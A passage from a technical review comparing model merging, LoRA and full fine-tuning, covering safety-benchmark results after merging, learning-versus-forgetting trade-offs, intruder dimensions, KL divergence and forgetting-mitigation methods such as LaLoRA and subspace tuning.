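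Hu and colleagues merged toward base models, which have had no such training, and used two safety-related tests. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written, often subtly hateful statements about social groups, and a higher score is better. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, so a lower score means the model knows less about them.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B: WMDP |
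|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Giving the base model just a 10% share of the merge removed most of the improvement on ToxiGen. Gemma lost 28.2 of the 43.2 points it had gained from alignment training, and Qwen lost its entire gain. Yet Gemma's IFEval score at the same setting was 76.2%, less than a point below the instruction-tuned model's, so a developer who tested only instruction following would miss the loss on ToxiGen.

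The size of the drop is suspicious, however. Qwen's ToxiGen score stayed between 57.8 and 59.3 from λ = 0.1 to 0.9, then jumped to 82.8 for the instruction-tuned model. The smallest Qwen model's MATH scores had a similar jump, possibly because the prompt format differed. If the merged models received different prompts on ToxiGen too, the true loss could be much smaller.

The meaning of the ToxiGen scores is also unclear. Hu and colleagues say the test measures generated toxicity, but its creators designed the dataset for detecting hate speech. Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 at every λ from 0 to 0.5, as would happen if it gave nearly every statement the same label. The results may therefore show that merged models became worse at recognizing hate speech rather than more willing to write it. Neither test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

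Hu and colleagues' scores do not fully support their claim that no merged model is less safe than its base model. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, which tests knowledge of hazardous subjects, all nine Gemma merges scored above their higher-scoring parent, by up to 2.4 points. These differences are small, but if merging improves knowledge in general, one would expect it to raise scores on hazardous subjects as well as on ordinary science questions.

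They also argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This is a reasonable point about people who set out to misuse open models. It is less relevant to a company that replaces its assistant with a merged version, because its safety should then be compared with the old assistant's. A merged model may also be easier to misuse than the base model if it follows instructions better without refusing more often.

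Adding alignment training to a model by merging is the reverse of what Hu and colleagues did. *MergeAlign* (2025) adds an alignment vector, meaning the task vector for alignment training, to models specialized in a particular field, and this made them safer. The general form of such a merge is task arithmetic with a separate mixing weight for each vector:

new weights = base weights + λ₁ × domain vector + λ₂ × alignment vector.

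Raising λ₂ adds more of the safety training but can also interfere with the specialist's skills, as happened when Ren and colleagues merged specialists in different subjects. A developer would need to test both refusals and performance in the specialist field at each value of λ₂.

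## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning: learning and forgetting

Unlike merging, which repairs a model after training, LoRA limits how much the model changes during training, so it can reduce learning as well as forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured both in "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less," which shaped later work on this trade-off. Their detailed results are more mixed than the title suggests, and later experiments have challenged both of its claims.

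### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues trained the base model Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, both by instruction tuning and by continued pretraining on ordinary text from the new field.

| Training | Data | Length of training | Target test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | Python code from GitHub | 0.25 to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | Mathematical web pages | 0.25 to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K |
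| Code, instruction tuning | Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, 73 million tokens | 1 to 16 epochs | HumanEval |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | MetaMathQA, 103 million tokens | 1 to 16 epochs | GSM8K |

HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and the GSM8K test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems. To measure forgetting, the team averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues), WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). A higher average means less forgetting. Random guessing would score about 33%, because WinoGrande has two options per question and the others usually have four.

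They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks (r) of 16, 64 and 256. They applied LoRA to both the attention and the feed-forward blocks and kept the scaling factor α/r at 2. They also searched for the best learning rate for each method, and the choice mattered more for LoRA. In their instruction-tuning searches, no rate besides the best one gave LoRA even 90% of its best score, while two or three other rates did so for full fine-tuning.

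### What each method learned

LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. After 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4% on HumanEval, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. The gap was wider in mathematics, where rank 256 peaked at 20.3% on GSM8K and full fine-tuning at 29.3%. Rank 16 finished at 15.8%, barely above the base model's 14.5%.

In instruction tuning, a high rank closed most of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On code, rank 256 reached 49.8% after four epochs, level with the 49.7% that full fine-tuning reached after eight. Ranks 16 and 64 scored only 35.8% and 41.7% after four epochs. On mathematics, rank 64 reached 62.4%, close to the best scores for rank 256 (63.4%) and full fine-tuning (64.2%). Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks were enough for mathematics because word problems in English are closer than code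 to the pretraining data.

LoRA's poor result in continued pretraining on code may partly reflect the learning rate. The team found that LoRA's best rate in instruction tuning was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, yet for continued pretraining on code they list 10⁻⁵ for both methods, the lowest rate in the range they recommend trying. Their published searches cover only instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether a higher rate would have helped LoRA learn more, or how much more it would have forgotten.

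### The trade-off in each case

By the end of training on code, LoRA had forgotten much less than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, LoRA at rank 256 averaged 61.7% on the other tasks and full fine-tuning averaged 54.5%. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning, LoRA at rank 64 averaged 50.9% and full fine-tuning averaged 41.4%, which is not far above guessing. After training on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 and full fine-tuning differed by less than one percentage point. The averages were 61.6% for LoRA and 61.8% for full fine-tuning after continued pretraining, and 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning after instruction tuning.

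These figures compare models that were trained for equally long but may have learned different amounts. The next table compares runs with similar scores on the target task.

| Training | LoRA run, rank 256 | Target task | Other tasks | Full fine-tuning run | Target task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% | 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
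| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% | 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 4 epochs | 49.8% | 63.1% | 8 epochs | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 4 epochs | 62.5% | 59.9% | 2 epochs | 64.1% | 59.9% |

LoRA's clearest success was in instruction tuning on code. It matched the best HumanEval score from full fine-tuning and scored 18.5 points higher on the other tasks. Even one epoch of full fine-tuning lowered the score on the other tasks to 59.5%, so no full fine-tuning run beat this LoRA run on either measure.

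LoRA also had the better trade-off in continued pretraining on code, but only at lower levels of learning. When both methods had trained on 20 billion tokens, LoRA scored 7.2 points higher on other tasks. At roughly equal learning, its advantage was 1.8 points, and it needed five times as much data as full fine-tuning to learn that much. Only full fine-tuning reached HumanEval scores above 22.4%, so its longer runs are also on the frontier between learning and forgetting, despite their heavy forgetting.

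Full fine-tuning was clearly better in continued pretraining on mathematics. After 4 billion tokens, it had learned more and forgotten less than LoRA had with four times as much data. After 20 billion, it scored 9 points above LoRA's best GSM8K result and had forgotten about the same amount.

LoRA and full fine-tuning performed almost equally in instruction tuning on mathematics. At equal forgetting, full fine-tuning scored 1.6 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the standard error of a single score. LoRA at rank 64 scored 62.4% on GSM8K and 60.8% on other tasks after four epochs, so choosing it would mean giving up 1.7 points on GSM8K to keep 0.9 points elsewhere. Biderman and colleagues judge that full fine-tuning has the slightly better trade-off here.

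The claim that LoRA "forgets less" therefore does not show which method is better. LoRA was better for code and worse for mathematics, and the team trained only one model at each setting. Their three tests of forgetting also did not measure translation or instruction following, which other researchers have seen decline.

### A general instruction mixture

Developers seldom train a general assistant on code or mathematics alone, so Biderman and colleagues also trained models on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples that include conversations, science, code and step-by-step reasoning. The table shows scores after two and six epochs.

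| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | GSM8K | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.68 → 5.71 | 25.1% → 28.0% | 65.0% → 65.7% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 5.60 → 5.94 | 28.5% → 29.5% | 64.9% → 64.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.79 → 5.89 | 29.6% → 30.1% | 65.3% → 62.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.83 → 5.86 | 32.4% → 30.3% | 66.0% → 62.1% |

Every fine-tuned model scored far above the base model's 2.74 on MT-Bench, and every LoRA model was within one standard error of full fine-tuning. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it could miss a modest difference. The methods also scored similarly on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, at 49% to 51%.

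Which method forgot less depended on when training stopped. Full fine-tuning had the highest average on other tasks after two epochs and the lowest after six. The four extra epochs barely improved its chat score and lowered its mathematics score, so there was little reason to run them. A developer who stopped at two epochs would not have needed LoRA to prevent forgetting, because full fine-tuning had not yet caused any.

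### Regularization and varied answers

Dropout and weight decay are common ways to discourage overfitting. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step. Biderman and colleagues tried two strengths of each in instruction tuning on code. The resulting models learned and forgot about as much as those trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, except that weight decay generally did worse after 8 and 16 epochs. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as any of them and forgot less.

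Weight decay is a weak baseline for LoRA. It pulls weights toward zero, not toward their starting values, so there is no particular reason to expect it to protect old abilities. Lin and colleagues set a harder test in their RLHF experiments by penalizing changes from the starting model and by trying interpolation.

LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. The team generated 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the base model, among both correct and incorrect answers, and LoRA came in between. The team acknowledges that the count is crude, because two programs that differ only in a variable name count as different.

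A better test of useful variety is whether extra attempts solve more problems. If a model writes n solutions to a problem and c of them work, the chance that a random k of them include a working one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 working solutions out of 10, for instance, the chance is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. A model with more useful variety should gain more as k rises.

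Biderman and colleagues calculated this for k up to 256. LoRA narrowed the gap as k rose, but its extra variety never led it to solve more problems than full fine-tuning. They report in the main text that the two were equal from k = 64, but in the appendix that full fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

### When LoRA learns as much

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from September 2025, describes when LoRA can match full fine-tuning in supervised training. It must cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward blocks, and its matrices must have room for the information in the training data. (In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough.)

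Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on an instruction-following dataset and part of a reasoning dataset, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate in every condition and compared losses, which are less noisy than benchmark scores, but did not measure forgetting. At high ranks, the loss fell almost exactly as it did with full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it fell at the same rate at first and then more slowly, with the slowdown starting sooner at smaller ranks.

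LoRA's performance depends on where its parameters are placed as well as how many it has. Rank 256 on the attention blocks alone did worse than rank 128 on the feed-forward blocks alone, although both have about 250 million parameters. Lin and colleagues saw almost the opposite in RLHF, where LoRA needed a far higher rank when it left out the attention blocks. Applying LoRA to all the blocks was a safe choice in both studies.

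The article's rough estimates of capacity can be applied to Llama-2-7B. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. LoRA on all the blocks of Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million parameters for each unit of rank, which gives these limits:

| Rank | LoRA parameters | Tokens it could memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million |
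| 64 | 160 million | 320 million |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion |

The 20 billion tokens used for continued pretraining far exceed the capacity of even rank 256, which fits LoRA's poor results there. The instruction data for code had only 73 million tokens, so rank 64 should have had ample capacity, yet it scored 8 points below rank 256 after four epochs. Either the estimate overstates LoRA's capacity or low ranks also make training less efficient.

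LoRA needs less computation per token than full fine-tuning because it does not calculate gradients for the frozen weights. For an N × N matrix and rank r, Thinking Machines count 3N² multiplications and additions per token with full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA. At rank 256 and N = 4096, LoRA needs 79% as much computation per token. When it needs five times as many tokens, as in continued pretraining on code, its total computation is about four times that of full fine-tuning.

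Large batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. Biderman and colleagues used batches of 768 examples for instruction tuning on mathematics and 192 for everything else, so batch size could explain LoRA's slight disadvantage in instruction tuning on mathematics. It is less likely to explain the larger gap in continued pretraining on mathematics.

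*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studied the same model with 100,000 MetaMathQA examples. Changing the batch size alone moved LoRA's accuracy by more than 10%, even with a new learning rate chosen for each size. The smallest batch was not always best, and the best size depended much more on the amount of data than on the rank. A comparison at a single batch size can therefore make LoRA look considerably worse than it is.

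### Seventy-two matched comparisons

The broadest recent comparison comes from Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on data from four customers. Each run used 5,000 examples for one epoch, and the LoRA runs used rank 64 on all linear layers. They tested two batch sizes, which gave 72 pairs of runs. Each pair compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and differed only in the method and its learning rate.

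Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss on held-out data than LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The median for individual models ranged from 97% to 99%. If full fine-tuning lowered the loss from 1.00 to 0.50, LoRA at 98% would lower it to 0.51. LoRA still learns less by this measure, but the difference would rarely matter.

This small loss did not make LoRA worse at the customers' tasks. In a separate experiment with one to eight epochs, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the task scores. These scores need some caution because the company generated the training examples by revising a model's answers until they passed the same evaluation. The scores measure how well a model learned to pass that evaluation, which may differ from how useful its answers are.

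Raising the rank above 64 hardly helped. Rank 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 in three of four tests and raised it slightly in the other. This seems to conflict with the code experiments on Llama-2-7B, in which rank 256 did much better than rank 64, but the small datasets here may explain the difference. O'Neill and colleagues also held α at 32 as they raised the rank, which halved the scaling factor each time the rank doubled. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks work best when α rises with the rank, so the Baseten tests may understate the benefit of high ranks.

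### Repeated passes and instruction following

O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters and one of 1.7 billion for one, two, four or eight epochs. Held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, while task scores held steady or improved. A developer who looked only at task scores might therefore keep training.

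Instruction following got worse with more epochs in about half of the cases. In the worst example, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 78% to 73% after two epochs of full fine-tuning on customer-support data, and to 34% after eight. The fine-tuned models also did worse than their starting models on the other three customers' tasks.

Here LoRA lowered IFEval scores about as much as full fine-tuning did, with similar or better scores on the target task. IFEval measures an ability that alignment training is meant to create, so this result is probably more relevant to developers who customize an assistant than the effect of code training on common-sense questions.

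Training on 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 for the same number of steps lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Training LoRA on these larger datasets for four epochs instead of one lowered the IFEval score in 10 of 12 cases, by 15 points on average. Each IFEval test used only 50 prompts, so individual results are noisy, but the direction is consistent.

Other training choices affected forgetting more than LoRA did. In full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the usual optimizer, AdamW, with Muon, a newer one. Task scores were about the same, but IFEval scores were higher on all four datasets, by 9 points on average. In another test, they trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs without lowering the learning rate toward the end. The loss was nearly the same as with the usual schedule, but IFEval was 15% instead of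 39%. The optimizer test used one model per dataset and the schedule test used a single run, so both need repeating.

### Learning rates and forgetting at equal learning

A lower learning rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, so lowering it could have the same effect as using LoRA. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) tests this idea and reproduces the original pattern when each method uses only the rate at which it learns best. When the rate varies, however, some full fine-tuning run learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

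This is a serious objection, because Biderman and colleagues traced their frontiers by varying training length and rank, but not learning rate. However, the new frontiers are for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and do not show that a lower learning rate would close the 18.5-point gap for Llama-2-7B in instruction tuning on code. Repeating that experiment with several learning rates for full fine-tuning would test this directly.

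The learning rate can also distort comparisons of how much the methods learn. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at recognizing unsafe prompts when each method used a rate fixed in advance, with LoRA's ten times higher. For one of the two models, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at the fixed rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. Tuning the rates could therefore remove a gap of this size. In Baseten's tests, LoRA's best rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning, so the common rule of setting LoRA's rate ten times higher is only a starting point.

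*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares how much a model forgets under full fine-tuning and LoRA when it learns almost exactly the same amount with each. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on new answers from four question sets, using either full fine-tuning or rank-16 LoRA on the attention blocks.

| Question set | Learned: full fine-tuning | Learned: LoRA | Forgotten: full fine-tuning | Forgotten: LoRA |
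|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

LoRA forgot slightly less than full fine-tuning on two sets and slightly more on the other two, and the totals are almost identical. The low rank did not reduce overall forgetting in this experiment, though the model is small and the task is narrow.

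*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports similar forgetting with LoRA and full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that LoRA reduces forgetting mainly when the new task is far from what the model already does, as code was for Llama-2, and that translation required less change. The near-equal forgetting in mathematics fits this explanation. Baseten's results also fit if its customers' tasks were close to what the models could already do.

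*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a very different result for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which learned several classification tasks one after another. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but final accuracy across the tasks was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Since LoRA forgot so little and was still less accurate at the end, it must have learned the tasks much less well to begin with.

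## Why low-rank updates forget less, and when they do not

LoRA might protect old abilities for any of three reasons. Its update uses fewer directions than full fine-tuning, it may be smaller, and it may change the model's outputs less. These properties tend to go together, because a higher rank usually lets a model learn more, which moves its weights further and changes more of its answers. Each explanation still makes its own prediction:

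| Explanation | What forgetting should depend on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer directions | Rank of the update | At equal size, an update spread over more directions causes more forgetting |
| Smaller change | Length of the task vector | Updates of equal length cause equal forgetting, whatever their directions |
| Smaller shift in outputs | KL divergence from the starting model | Models with equal divergence have forgotten equally, whatever happened to their weights |

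Low rank itself matters only if forgetting depends on the number of directions in which the weights change. Otherwise, it helps by limiting the size of the update or the shift in the model's outputs, which a developer could limit in other ways.

### The number of directions

Any matrix is a sum of pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction. A piece's singular value is its strength, and the matrix's rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero.

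Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning barely changed the singular values of Llama-2-7B's weight matrices, but the update itself had a high rank, which grew during training and reached 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA update. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning naturally produces a low-rank change, at least on hard tasks such as code. It does not prove that the tasks need such a high rank, because nothing in full fine-tuning encourages a low one.

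The team suggests that this difference may explain why LoRA learns less. It is a less convincing explanation of why LoRA forgets less, since full fine-tuning on mathematics caused about as much forgetting as LoRA at rank 256. Raising LoRA's rank increased both forgetting and learning, so the effect of rank alone is unclear.

A more direct test comes from Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*. They found that LoRA concentrates its update in far fewer directions than its rank allows, and added a term to the training loss that rewards spreading it out. The term, called the Rényi-2 penalty, uses a measure of effective rank:

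effective rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the update's singular values. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7, because one direction dominates.

Sawada and Goyal trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. They set the LoRA rank to 896, the maximum for the matrices they adapted, so LoRA could in principle use every direction. The table gives effective ranks by a related formula based on entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

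| Method | Effective rank | Perplexity on the training mixture | Perplexity on encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 361 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Rényi-2 penalty, strength 0.01 | 668 | 4.38 | 15.3 |
| Rényi-2 penalty, strength 0.1 | 888 | 4.53 | 14.6 |
| LoRA with a cap on singular values | 583 | 4.40 | 15.7 |

Using more directions reduced forgetting and improved learning, the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. The benefit was larger at higher ranks. At a strength of 0.01, the penalty lowered perplexity on encyclopedia text by 1.04 at rank 512, by 0.34 at rank 128 and by almost nothing at rank 4. Results on two 3-billion-parameter models were similar, although one learned noticeably less at rank 16.

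The last row of the table complicates this interpretation, because capping the largest singular value gave nearly the same benefit as the weaker penalty without rewarding a higher effective rank. Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effect of the number of directions from the effect of the update's size. The penalty may help mainly by preventing a few directions from becoming very strong.

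### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, identified strong new directions as a cause of forgetting. They call these intruder dimensions and detect them as follows:

1. Calculate the singular vectors of a weight matrix, meaning the directions of its pieces, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the strongest few from the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten.
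3. Measure the cosine similarity between each of these and every original singular vector. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.
4. Count a vector as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, then add up the counts across the model.

A vector can have low cosine similarity to every original singular vector even though those vectors span the whole space. An equal mix of 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, to each. Intruder dimensions appear when LoRA adds a component in such a direction that is strong enough to rank among the matrix's strongest components.

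Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Biderman and colleagues' LoRA models at ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2048 had none. In a smaller model, training only one of LoRA's two matrices sharply reduced the number of intruder dimensions, so multiplying two trained matrices seems to make them more common.

The team also tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks. On four of them, LoRA's accuracy at every rank was either higher than full fine-tuning's or within about a percentage point of it. LoRA caused less forgetting on all six, as measured by loss on text like that used in pretraining. Weaker learning therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the team used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning,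 and a lower one might have narrowed the difference in forgetting.

On one task, raising LoRA's learning rate left final accuracy about the same but produced more intruder dimensions, and at high rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing the scaling constant α at 8 instead of twice the rank also made forgetting much worse at similar accuracy, even though the updates had a lower effective rank. This is further evidence against the idea that updates with fewer directions cause less forgetting.

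The two sets of runs used to compare α values may also have differed in something other than α. Full fine-tuning does not use α, yet its accuracy on one large task was 86.2% in one set and 87.5% in the other.

Across the runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. The correlation for Llama-2-7B was 0.59. Neither model showed a statistically significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the target task.

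To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B when they halved that intruder's singular value. Changes are relative to the unmodified LoRA model, so −25% in the last column means that a quarter of the rise in pretraining loss disappeared.

| Training data | LoRA rank | Change in target accuracy | Change in forgetting |
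|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Mathematics | 64 | −4.4% | −22.3% |
| Mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Shrinking the intruder directions restored some of the model's general ability to predict text in every case, though it usually slightly reduced performance on the target task. As a control, shrinking an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

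That control is too easy to beat, because weakening part of the original model should make the model worse. Ordinary interpolation, which shrinks the whole LoRA update, would be a harder comparison. In the earlier quadratic example, interpolation removes a quarter of the forgetting and loses less than 2% of the learning, so the figures in the table could partly reflect the general benefit of moving back toward the starting model.

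Intruders also cannot explain why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, since full fine-tuning produces almost none. They are more useful for explaining differences between LoRA runs, though even there, unfamiliar directions are not always harmful. Sawada and Goyal looked at all directions, not just the strongest ten, and found that those with no close match in the original matrix carried 96% of the total singular value after plain LoRA and 97% with the Rényi-2 penalty. Forgetting was lower with the penalty even though this share was not.

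Intruder dimensions can accumulate when a model learns several tasks in sequence. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each finished LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. The model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. This conflicts with the sequential experiments on BERT, where LoRA caused almost no forgetting, so low rank does not reliably prevent forgetting over a series of tasks.

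### Shift in the model's outputs

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that forgetting depends on how far training shifts a model's outputs on the new task. They first compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty) on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training dozens of models with different settings on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

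They then looked for a quantity that could predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the average KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)].

Here π₀ and π are the starting and fine-tuned models, and the sum covers all possible answers y. The invented example below shows why two equally accurate models can have different divergences. Answers A and B are right, and C is wrong.

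| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model that still prefers A | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned model that now prefers B | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.28 |

Both fine-tuned models are right 96% of the time, but the one that switched to B has moved twice as far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the existing preference because it strengthens correct answers the model already gives. Supervised training pushes the model toward whatever answers the dataset contains, which may all be B.

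Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small image network that could recognize digits and clothing. They trained it further to answer any even digit with an even digit and any odd digit with an odd one, then measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the correct labels with the lowest possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm.

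The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models, where a quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation. Across all the models, methods and datasets in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Those estimates used only 100 examples each, so noise may account for part of the difference.

Penalizing output shift during training can worsen forgetting, which is unexpected if the shift causes forgetting. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial questions. The model's average on five unrelated tests fell to 23.6 without a penalty and to 10.6 with the strongest penalty. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy on the financial questions, from 73.4% to 66.0%. On science questions, stronger penalties had no consistent effect. Ouyang and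 colleagues also got disappointing results from a heavy KL penalty in RLHF.

These failures show that a quantity can predict forgetting even when penalizing it is not a good way to control forgetting. They do not refute the correlation, partly because Chavan and colleagues penalized the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀).

It is still unclear whether rank affects forgetting when output shift is equal. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight change nor the rank of the gradients consistently predicted forgetting, which suggests that any extra effect of rank is small. But their main comparison was between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A direct test would be to train many models with LoRA and many with full fine-tuning, pair each LoRA model with a fully fine-tuned one that has the same divergence on the new task, and check whether the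 LoRA models forgot less.

### Protecting particular weights

A penalty on the size of weight changes treats every weight alike, although some matter much more to old abilities than others. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimate each LoRA weight's importance before training. They run the starting model on a small sample of older tasks and square the gradient for each weight. A large value suggests that changing the weight would do a lot of harm. Their method, LaLoRA, then trains on

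new-task loss + strength × Σ importance × (change in weight)².

The name refers to the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss around the starting model as a quadratic bowl. Setting every importance to 1 turns the formula into a plain L2 penalty, so comparing the two penalties tests whether it matters where the model changes as well as how much.

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K math problems at rank 16 and averaged the results over three runs. They chose one penalty strength to favor retention and another to favor learning.

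| Method | Mathematics | Older tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 24.8% | 60.9% |
| L2 penalty, favoring retention | 18.4% | 65.7% |
| L2 penalty, favoring learning | 24.8% | 63.3% |
| LaLoRA, favoring retention | 24.0% | 64.9% |
| LaLoRA, favoring learning | 25.3% | 63.5% |

Limiting the size of the update clearly helps, since even a weak L2 penalty recovered 2.4 points on older tasks without lowering the mathematics score. LaLoRA was hardly better when its penalty was weak. Its advantage appeared with strong penalties, when it scored 4.0 points higher than plain LoRA on older tasks and 0.8 lower in mathematics, while the L2 penalty scored 4.8 higher and 6.4 lower.

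LaLoRA's sample of older tasks came from the same three datasets used to measure forgetting, which gave it an advantage. Estimating importance from just one dataset still reduced forgetting on all three, but the results are weaker evidence about abilities unlike any of the sampled tasks.

### Protecting most directions

Chavan and colleagues' own method, subspace tuning, needs no data from older tasks. It assumes that the strongest directions in a weight matrix support the model's existing abilities, and confines training to the weakest. At each step, the optimizer proposes a change to all the weights, and the method removes every part that touches a protected direction:

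applied update = (I − UUᵀ) × proposed update × (I − VVᵀ).

U and V contain the protected output and input directions, and I is the identity matrix. By default, the method protects 99% of the directions. An optional refresh recalculates the protected directions from the current weights every few steps, which gives the model more freedom to learn.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning examples in science, finance, pathology and medicine. They compared subspace tuning with full fine-tuning and with OPLoRA, a LoRA variant that normally protects at most 128 of the strongest directions. These are averages over the four subjects:

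| Method | Target task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OPLoRA, published settings | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| OPLoRA, protecting 99% of directions | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Subspace tuning | 75.7 | 79.6 |
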